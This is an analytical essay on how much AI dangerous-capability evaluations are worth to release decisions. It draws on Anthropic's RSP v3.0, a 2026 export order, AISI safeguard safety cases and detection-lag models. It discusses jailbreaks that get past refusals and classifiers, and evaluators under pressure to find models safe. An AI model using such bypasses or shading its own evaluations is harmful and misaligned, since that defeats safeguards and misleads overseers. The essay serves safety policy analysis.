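OpenAI's newer tools let it act on weaker evidence. If monitors flag a serious violation, staff are expected to pause that activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company can also stop the output of a single job within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Stopping one job by mistake does little harm, so it can be worth doing even when danger is unlikely. But the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of that used by the model activity it monitored.

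### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every user.

The restriction by nationality had the same effect as withdrawing both models, although it looks more targeted on paper. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send private letters restricting chip exports to particular buyers, but it had never issued such a broad restriction.

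The government did not publish the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic believed the order was based on a report of one narrow method, asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

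If Anthropic was right, a harmless model would have produced the same result, so the report should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. The government may have known more than it disclosed, or may have taken one bypass as a sign that worse ones existed. Either way, new evidence changed a coarse decision, but nobody outside the government can check whether the change was an improvement.

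By 27 June the Commerce Department had allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported method, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of cases, but SecurityBrief notes that it increased the risk of false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing.

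A narrow classifier was therefore a possible response, but none existed on 12 June. The government could reasonably argue that it needed a stopgap while Anthropic built one. But the government had milder options than an order that shut everyone out. For example, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

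### How strong a safeguard is

In the running example, the calculation for the fixed safeguard used a harm reduction of exactly 80%, but no developer knows this figure for a real safeguard. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

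Real attempts are not independent, and refusal is only one layer of defense. OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for patterns of abuse across conversations, so an attacker who keeps trying may lose their account. Anthropic relies on a similar combination. It suspects that nobody can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them hard to find and to block them quickly.

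AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a developer could use tests of such layers to estimate risk. AISI and collaborators including the research organisation Redwood Research wrote an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, a developer has testers attack each safeguard and measures how much effort they need to get past it. The developer uses these measurements to estimate how much the safeguards together would slow an attacker down. It then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", along with the results of dangerous capability evaluations and an analysis of likely attackers, to calculate how much misuse would remain.

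In this example with invented figures, 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for a certain attack, and 0.1% of them would succeed with its full help. Without safeguards, the developer should expect one successful attack a year. If testers find that getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours, and experts judge that 95% of attackers would give up first, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. A developer that accepts at most 0.1 a year can release the model.

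Then somebody publishes a jailbreak that reduces the work to ten hours, so only 60% of attackers give up. The expected number rises to 0.4 a year, above the limit. AISI's example includes this kind of change. In it, the developer keeps measuring risk after release, for instance by paying people who report new jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimate becomes unacceptable.

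With this method, the release decision no longer has to depend on the capability evaluation alone. If the evaluation showed that only 0.01% of attackers would succeed with the model's full help, the risk in this invented example would already be at the limit with no safeguards. If it showed 1%, the original safeguards would be too weak by a factor of five. The developer could respond to either result by changing the strength of the safeguards. The least certain input is the share of attackers who would give up, because testers can measure how long they take to break a safeguard, but nobody can run an experiment on how persistent terrorists are.

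### Open weights and stolen weights

The government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. That difference affects how much a mistake costs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a serious weakness is discovered after release and causes $10 million of damage a week until it is fixed. If the developer hosts the model and needs two weeks to fix it, the expected loss is $400,000. If the weights are public and the weakness stays useful to attackers for two years, the expected loss is $20.8 million. Because public weights cannot be recalled, an evaluation before an open release can be worth more than one before a hosted release, even though the developer has fewer ways to respond to the result.

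Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, a thief who copies them can run the model without its classifiers, user checks or monitoring. Anthropic's policy therefore combines safeguards against misuse with security against theft. For models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protection roughly equal to the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights.

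Withholding a model does not remove all the harm it could do, because it could still be stolen from the company's computers. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it improved the encryption and protection of the model's weights before it had decided on a release date.

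## What evaluations are worth beyond the immediate release decision

OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra's weights because of early evaluation results, a decision separate from whether to release the model. Cases like this underlie an objection to the premise that evaluations are valuable only for the decisions they improve. Even if a developer would release a model in the same form whatever the tests found, the results could help it prepare safeguards early or aim them better. They could also inform governments and the public, or show which forecasts about AI were right.

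All four uses involve later decisions, often made by other people. Whether the results have any value for those decisions depends on what the people making them can do.

### Later decisions and other people's decisions

Building a good safeguard can take longer than testing a model. With a few months' warning, Anthropic might have launched Fable 5 on the same date, but with a more precise biology classifier that diverted far fewer questions from students and doctors. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets out plans for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. A model that reaches the threshold might gain a critical capability before the next round of tests. The developer can choose when to start work on a safeguard and how large a team to assign.

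Governments also need time to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives a method for working out which emergency responses a government must have ready, and by when. One of its tests is whether a well-meaning government that already had the response would know and agree that it should use it now. Evaluation results can help a government know this but may do little to bring about agreement.

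An evaluation can be valuable even if it doesn't affect whether or when a model is released, because it can help the developer choose which safeguard to build. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will release a model next week whatever the evaluation finds. The expected harm is $40 million, all from one domain, which is equally likely to be biology or cybersecurity. The developer has time to build one classifier, which removes 80% of the harm in its own domain. If the developer guesses the domain, the classifier removes $16 million of expected harm on average. If an evaluation identifies the domain first, the classifier removes $32 million, so the evaluation is worth $16 million. The developer needs results broken down by task for this, because a total score doesn't show what to block.

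Results used in this way can go out of date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a deployment that testers assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once it has more powerful tools or different users.

Other people sometimes have better options than the developer for responding to an evaluation result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that a company or country may want to tell others about a system that criminals could misuse, so that those others can reduce the risk. It adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. A software company warned about such a system may be able to fix flaws in its software within days, while a legislature that wants to require screening of DNA orders may need years. Members of the public can do little with the result beyond voting and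 choosing which products to use.

Checking old forecasts helps governments and funders decide whose new forecasts to plan around. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mid-2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult benchmarks. Progress was faster than they expected, and experts underestimated it even more. In the laboratory trial with novices, however, forecasters expected far more of the participants with models to complete the core tasks than actually did. A planner who knew of both errors would expect test scores to rise quickly but would be slower to assume that practical skill rises with them.

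The organiser of two yearly AI forecasting surveys describes a similar purpose in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post. The surveys are meant to establish how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected and to identify accurate forecasters, not to produce forecasts that are directly useful for important decisions. So far, people who expected artificial general intelligence before 2030 have done about as well in the surveys as people who expected it later.

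### What a value-of-information analysis can include

An analyst can include all of these uses by listing the later decisions with the release decision and working out what each decision-maker would do after each result. If the decisions don't affect one another, their gains can be added together. In the example with one classifier, the release decision adds nothing to the total and the choice of domain adds $16 million.

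The value of a test also depends on what evidence will arrive later. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) finds that expecting free information in the future can lead people to acquire more information now. In the running example, each of two tests was worth nothing alone, but together they were worth $8.2 million. A developer that will get the second result free before it has to decide should therefore be willing to pay up to $8.2 million for the first.

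So the objection broadens the premise but doesn't refute it. An evaluation can be worth running because of a choice that someone else will make a year later. But anyone who justifies an evaluation this way should be able to name the person, the choice, the deadline and at least one result that would change what the person does, not just say that the results might inform someone.

Accountability is harder to include in a standard calculation of what tests are worth. Suppose a regulator tests every new model. Developers know this, so they all install good safeguards beforehand and every model passes. The results never change what the regulator does, so the calculation, which takes the developers' behaviour as given, would value the tests at zero. Yet some developers would probably install weaker safeguards if the testing stopped, so the analyst has to compare what happens with the tests to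 what would happen without them. The benefit still comes from better decisions, but developers make those decisions before there are any results, because they expect to be tested.

People who live with a risk may have a right to know about it even if they can do nothing with the information. *Free Information Acquisition* describes such information as having no instrumental value, but it may still have value of another kind. An analyst could count withholding it as a loss, but the size of that loss would come from a moral judgement, and the rest of the calculation would not help to set it. Anyone who thinks the right limits what companies may do, whatever the benefits, would refuse to assign the loss a number.

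The premise therefore holds only for an evaluation's value as a means to something else. The exception may not justify much extra testing, though. If people have a right to know what a company has found, the company has a reason to publish its existing results, but that right is a reason to run another test only if the company also owes people an effort to find out.

### Waiting for evidence before an irreversible step

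Developers can also use the release decision itself to keep later choices open. Economists have studied this since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in the same year Claude Henry, analysed decisions about whether to develop wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns how valuable each use is. An owner who ignores this and plans with today's averages will undervalue preservation in the first period by

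E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and θ is what the owner will learn. This difference is the option value. It can never be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker.

Publishing a model's weights is a similarly permanent step. In the running example, never releasing the model costs $100 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $2 billion. If the chance of danger is 4%, publishing has an expected loss of $80 million, so it is better than withholding the model for good. But the developer can also wait, which costs $10 million a month, up to the full $100 million. Or it can spend the first month offering the model to a small group on its own servers, which costs $4 million in lost benefits and $0.8 million in expected harm.

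At the end of that month, the developer may get the result of the test with 80% sensitivity and 10% false positives. The test flags 12.8% of models like this one. The developer should publish a model that passes and withhold a flagged model for good, losing the remaining 90. Dangerous models that pass add 16 to the expected loss. If the developer waits, its total expected loss is 10 + 0.128 × 90 + 16, or about 37.5.

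| First month | Expected loss if no evidence is coming | Expected loss if the test result arrives after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 80 | 80 |
| Withhold the model | 90 | 37.5 |
| Limited access on the developer's servers | 84.8 | 32.3 |

If no evidence is coming, the developer should publish at once, because delay only adds to the losses. If an evaluation result is a month away, the same developer with the same 4% estimate should begin with limited access, because it could not act on the result after publishing.

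The option value of withholding the model for the first month, in Arrow and Fisher's sense, is 52.5 (90 minus 37.5). *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, favors comparing waiting with the best immediate commitment, which gives 42.5. Fisher explains that the ability to postpone the decision and the information the decision-maker will gain are each valuable only because of the other, and this holds on either measure.

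Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive. That value also depends on when the information arrives. If the test result in the example takes five months, waiting for it is still better than publishing now, with an expected loss of 72.4. If it takes six months, the expected loss from waiting rises to 81.1, and the developer should publish now.

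The expectation of learning more can also favour doing more now. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, look at lakes that may never recover if pollution continues for too long. Because waiting could do permanent damage, the prospect of better information can strengthen the case for building a treatment plant now. An AI developer that leaves its model weights poorly protected while it waits for better evidence makes a similar mistake, because it cannot undo a theft.

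Even when delay keeps choices open, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that it is better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more beneficial. A rival might publish a comparable model in the meantime, and then the evaluation result would hardly matter. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions of option value theory need modifying when a decision-maker can choose any level of development. A developer that can widen access gradually therefore shouldn't assume that expecting more evidence always justifies the smallest first step.

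Option value is also not always large compared with other uncertainties. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, summarised by the OECD, found that option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

### A model of how late the warning comes

Waiting for evidence is useful only if testers detect the danger in time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that each test targets one level of it. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate. There are no false positives, so the estimate is never too high. If r(u) is the rate at which testers detect danger at level u, the chance that they have missed a crossing of threshold y* by the time the true level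 is y is

exp(−∫<sub>y*</sub><sup>y</sup> r(u) du)

In the paper's illustrations, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models move up one point per period. With a detection rate of 2 per point, testers notice the crossing half a period late on average. With a rate of 0.5, they notice it about 1.5 periods late, and there is an 8% chance that they still haven't noticed when models reach the top of the scale.

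Now suppose testers have few tests for levels above 6, so the rate there falls to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing altogether becomes about 9% for the testers with the better tests and 41% for the others. If the threshold itself lies in the range with few tests, both groups have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

If testers concentrate all the tests far above the threshold, they lose track of how close models are to it, and governments have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that starting late leaves testers less time to build the tests and less data on where to aim them. In a simulation of competition between developers, investment in new tests declined after a good start. The estimates stayed accurate for a while, then fell far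 behind just after models passed the threshold.

Detection does not help if the developer dismisses the first warning as a false alarm, and the paper lists such dismissals among the barriers to good testing. The model's main weakness is that nobody knows the real detection rates. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that the rates were hard to infer from them.

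*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) replaced the abstract scale with data on how long tasks take a human. Tasks that took a human twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run, so the hardest tasks use most of the budget. Halving the budget removes only about one doubling from the top of the task-length range, while cutting it to a tenth removes more than three.

Bova simulated an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030. A full evaluation covered tasks from those that the AI system would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete 10% of the time, and testers who were short of money dropped the hardest tasks first. The threshold was the ability to do tasks that take a human about two weeks. The simulation compared two ways of scoring the results:

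- A weighted score adds up the success rates, with more weight on harder tasks. It worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, testers detected the crossing late, and increasingly often they never detected it.
- A logistic estimate fits a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. It performed well even under large budget cuts.

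The difference arises because when testers drop hard tasks, a system can't earn points on them, but testers can still extend a fitted curve beyond the tasks they used. But the comparison favours the logistic estimate, because the simulated systems followed exactly the kind of curve it fits. Bova also assumed that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months. METR put the figure at about 3.6 months in November 2026, so a warning seven months late is now almost two doublings late instead of one.

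### Whether a test needs a planned response

If detecting a dangerous capability is useful only when somebody responds, perhaps testers should first decide what response a result should prompt. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, judges ideas for evaluations by whether testers can measure the result rigorously, whether it gives a signal across a wide range of ability, whether the capability is clearly worrying, and whether it motivates a useful response. On this view, a good safety evaluation creates a point at which everyone expects somebody to act. Testers who don't know what action their test should prompt would often do better to work that out first, because often nobody else will. Ngo also expects model releases, demonstrations and minor disasters to prompt more action than evaluations do.

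Some critics of evaluations doubt that any score will persuade legislators unless it comes with a recommendation and a means of enforcement. Others reply that, besides persuading people, evaluations keep experts aware of what models can do, which helps them judge, for example, when AI could take over part of the work on AI safety.

Keeping experts informed is a good reason for testing when they have choices to make, such as which problem to work on next. It is a better reason for running cheap benchmarks than for studies like the $1.9 million laboratory trial, where the sponsor should have a decision in mind. Planning for only one response can also make a test too narrow. Ngo's criterion of a signal over a wide range helps avoid this, because a test built around one pass mark is informative only while models are near it. A graded result can help people with different thresholds, including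 some whose decisions the testers didn't anticipate.

### The 2026 argument over forecasting

People who fund forecasting have had much the same dispute. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The post argues that nobody can point to a forecast that demonstrably improved a decision about anything that matters, and contrasts this with campaigns that moved hundreds of millions of hens out of cages.

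The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in a comment on the same post that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on safeguards and advised senior American national security officials, but that most details were confidential. In one public example, participants in a forecasting tournament expected AI to reach near-top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, which partly inspired a large funder to pay for better benchmarks. The head of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, said the centre had informed decisions at leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team.

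Both have a professional interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check the confidential cases. Influencing a decision also does not necessarily improve it. Another participant was running a randomised trial of the question and knew of no earlier one.

The Swift Centre's head, a former Treasury adviser, also criticizes the field in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, complaining that forecasters give precise answers to questions officials haven't asked. The article argues that officials care little about a 2% gain in accuracy, and that the real benefit comes when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. At a June 2026 conference described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained that words can hide such gaps, since "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from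 a 20% to an 80% chance. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told the same audience that researchers should begin with questions policymakers care about.

The defenders and this critic from inside the field therefore agree that accuracy alone is not enough. Forecasts that compare the available responses are the easiest to use. The institute collected some in its biosecurity survey by asking how much a package of safeguards would reduce the risk of a major epidemic. An official who knows what the package costs can act on the answer, whereas a forecast of the risk alone would not show how much the package could reduce it.

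## How severe, fixed consequences affect the evaluation itself

The calculations so far assume that a test's sensitivity and false positive rate do not depend on what happens after a positive result. This assumption is reasonable for a blood test, but less safe when a company tests its own model and a positive result would force it to stop development. The people who run and interpret the test then have a strong reason to avoid that result.

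Severe, fixed consequences can bias an evaluation even if nobody lies. Evaluators decide how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities, which proxy tasks to use, and whether a score just above the threshold is a fluke. Reasonable people could disagree about each choice. If most of the choices slightly favor finding the model safe, the test will miss dangerous models more often.

### Pressure at Anthropic before February 2026

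Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described this pressure when the company published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Under the previous version, Anthropic had given the impression that it would pause if it could not provide the protections each capability threshold required. People at the company generally understood the next thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research to require security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

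Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky expected the declaration to bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

This is one person's account, and he was defending a change that he had promoted for a year. It is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show that any evaluation reached the wrong result. The evaluators had a lot of room for judgement, though. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

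### What a distorted test is worth

In the running example, a developer with a 5% prior can only release or withhold its model. The test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate is worth $57 million to the developer. Suppose pressure on the evaluators lowers the sensitivity to 40%.

Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous. The test now flags 20 of them instead of 40, along with the same 190 harmless models. Averaged over all 1,000 models, withholding the 210 flagged models adds 21 to the expected loss, and releasing the 30 dangerous models that pass adds 60. The expected loss per model rises from 43 to 81, so the test is worth only 19.

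Pressure would probably also lead evaluators to dismiss some false alarms. At this prior, the value of the test is 95 × (sensitivity − false positive rate), as long as sensitivity is higher. If both rates halved, the test's value would also halve, to 28.5.

The distortion does more damage if nobody knows about it. A negative result lowers the estimate from 5% to 1.3% with the original test, but only to 3.8% with the distorted one. A government that took the distorted result at face value would think the risk was about a third of its true size. A distorted test can even be worse than no test. At the 1% prior, a developer that has the fixed safeguard and trusts the test will leave the safeguard off every model that passes. With sensitivity at 40%, its expected loss is 15.6, compared with 14 if it had skipped the test and applied the safeguard to every model.

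The amount of pressure depends on what a positive result requires the developer to do. Suppose the developer bears the full loss from withholding a model or adding the safeguard, but only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model. At the 5% prior, a model flagged by the undistorted test has a 17.4% chance of being dangerous. The developer's expected loss is about 35 if it releases the model and 100 if it withholds it. If the rule is to withhold every flagged model, admitting a positive result therefore increases the developer's loss by 65. If the rule requires only the safeguard, the developer's loss is 17, which is less than the loss from releasing the model unprotected, so the developer would want to know about the danger.

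This is a separate argument for finer response options, and it can apply even where the earlier ones fail. A milder response may be worth having because it reduces the pressure to make the test less sensitive. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, since nobody has measured how much a threatened pause lowers the sensitivity of an AI evaluation.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's earlier policy used one set of thresholds to assess risk, define what would make AI safe and bind the company. Version 3.0 separated these three uses. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months.

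A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. It presents evidence of what the models can do, describes the protections in place and gives the company's view of the overall risk. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk from competitors' models. But no finding in a report automatically stops a release. Karnofsky argued that the company would find it easier to be honest when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a drastic penalty.

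In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed language implying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The old promise was also conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

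### The case for fixed rules

A developer still has a reason to avoid the consequence when it is optional. Under a fixed rule, a developer that wants to release a dangerous model has to distort the test. If it can choose its own response, it can run the test honestly and ignore the result. In the running example, a developer that releases every model has an expected loss of 100, however accurate its test is. Requiring the developer to withhold every flagged model reduces the expected loss to 81, even with the distorted test.

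Fixed rules are also easier to check, because an outsider needs to know only the score, the threshold and what the company did next. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe. A company that badly wants to release a model can convince itself that its argument is strong. In the second of two posts on the policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will presumably judge its own arguments, and that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

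A company that will have to stop if its safeguards are not ready has a reason to build them early. Karnofsky concedes this, and believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something like the old policy. The work required help from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it. Mowshowitz worries that without the threat of a pause, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions and may not even keep the practical ability to stop.

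Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They do not expect people to react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raised the related concern that without a threshold that triggers a halt, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

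Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic for breaking a promise. Its employees had told outsiders that the policy was binding, and he argues that people relied on this in important decisions, so other companies' promises will now be harder to believe too. He repeats another critic's point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when a pause depends on the result, its experiment in governing itself has failed. One could accept Karnofsky's account of the pressure and still conclude that someone other than Anthropic should do the measuring.

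### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky's main reply is that nobody knows enough to write good rules years in advance. A rigid rule can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong protection, and staff who consider a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. He also doubts that strict promises restrain the companies that most need restraining, because a company with little interest in safety would drop the promise once it became expensive.

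He argues that the old policy encouraged preparation when its goals were ambitious but achievable, such as resistance to jailbreaks. In his view, security against the best-resourced states was not achievable, so staff had to choose between long shots and ordinary incremental work. He also thinks that fear of public embarrassment provided most of the motivation, and that it can still motivate a company because missing a goal on its roadmap would be embarrassing too.

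He thinks a unilateral pause would probably send the wrong signal. The evidence may remain unclear for a long time, as it did after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. A company that paused during that time would look alarmist, and some of its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but does not believe he could specify them well enough in advance to justify a commitment.

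The point about achievable goals is persuasive for the thresholds that worried him. If a company is never going to carry out a consequence, writing it into a policy leads the company either to distort the test or to break its promise. That justifies dropping unachievable rules, but it doesn't justify avoiding fixed rules altogether. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep, and they came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. They still think the company could have bound itself to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level.

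Mowshowitz also accepts that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block a release. So the two sides agree about how the old rule affected candour, but not about whether candour is worth much when the company can go ahead anyway.

### Mild consequences, fixed in advance

A consequence can be both mild and compulsory. This table compares several arrangements at the 5% prior, using the test with 20% false positives and the developer that bears a tenth of the harm. The losses are totals for everyone, including the developer.

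| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Developer releases every model | 100 |
| Developer must withhold flagged models, and pressure halves sensitivity | 81 |
| Developer must withhold flagged models, and the test stays honest | 43 |
| Developer may use the safeguard and chooses by its own costs | 38.3 |
| Developer must put the safeguard on every model | 30 |

If this developer is free to minimize its own costs, it adds the safeguard after a positive result and releases the model without it after a negative one. This leads to a lower loss than the strict rule, even with an honest test. But the result depends heavily on how much of the harm the developer bears. If it bore only a fiftieth, it would release flagged models without the safeguard, and the loss would be 100 again. The compulsory safeguard gives the lowest loss in either case.

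When a rule does depend on the evaluation result, dividing the consequence into smaller steps reduces the temptation to interpret a borderline result too favorably. If crossing a single line costs the company 100, a slightly generous reading of a borderline score saves it 100. If the same cost is spread over five lines, each generous reading saves only 20, and avoiding the whole cost requires a distortion large enough for a reviewer to notice. The drawback is that people can dispute five lines instead of one.

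Anthropic has also adopted measures that apply regardless of test results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, which could become longer over time. Similarly, when Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models could replace entry-level researchers, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the report would not depend on a disputed judgement.

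A positive result can also lead to more scrutiny instead of a restriction. Version 3.0 requires an external review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund consider that a very high bar, and Anthropic judges whether a model has reached it. Version 3.2, which took effect in April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request a review at other times and approve the choice of reviewers.

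### Who estimates the risk and who decides

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's subject experts draft the Risk Report and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

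The rewrite therefore removed the fixed penalty for an unwelcome estimate, but people who are also responsible for the release still decide the final estimate. They now have less reason to distort it, because they can accept a high estimate and release the model anyway. They would have to defend that choice in public, though, so a low estimate is still more convenient for them.

External evaluators are less involved in the decision. In the running example, restoring the test's sensitivity from 40% to 80% is worth 38, so an independent evaluator could be worth a large fee. But outsiders with too little access will also miss dangerous capabilities. If an independent evaluator's test had 50% sensitivity and the same 20% false positive rate, it would be worth 28.5, which is more than the distorted test but only half as much as the original.

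Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outsiders often can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Many have only days to run their tests, and two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper defines three levels of access, the deepest of which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings, train it further and see comprehensive information about how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that level for cases where deployment depends on the result. Deeper access takes more of the company's staff time and increases the risk of leaks, though they expect that safeguards used in other industries could manage both problems.

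Anthropic began to offer evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

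There is also no settled way to pay independent evaluators. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has some of the same reasons to be reassuring as the company's own staff. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and avoiding teams whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies.

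A government could make the decision instead, but Mowshowitz, who wants firmer limits, thinks this is also dangerous because officials with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it to pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

### How the reports and reviews worked in 2026

External reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic, as METR did over the first Risk Report, in February. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

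Two organisations can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. If crossing that line had required a pause, whether the model had crossed it would have mattered far more to the company than how dangerous it was. The review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date it assessed. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles in about that time. A review this late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it cannot affect the original decision.

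Readers also have to take much of the evidence on trust, even when an outsider can check the company's reasoning. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

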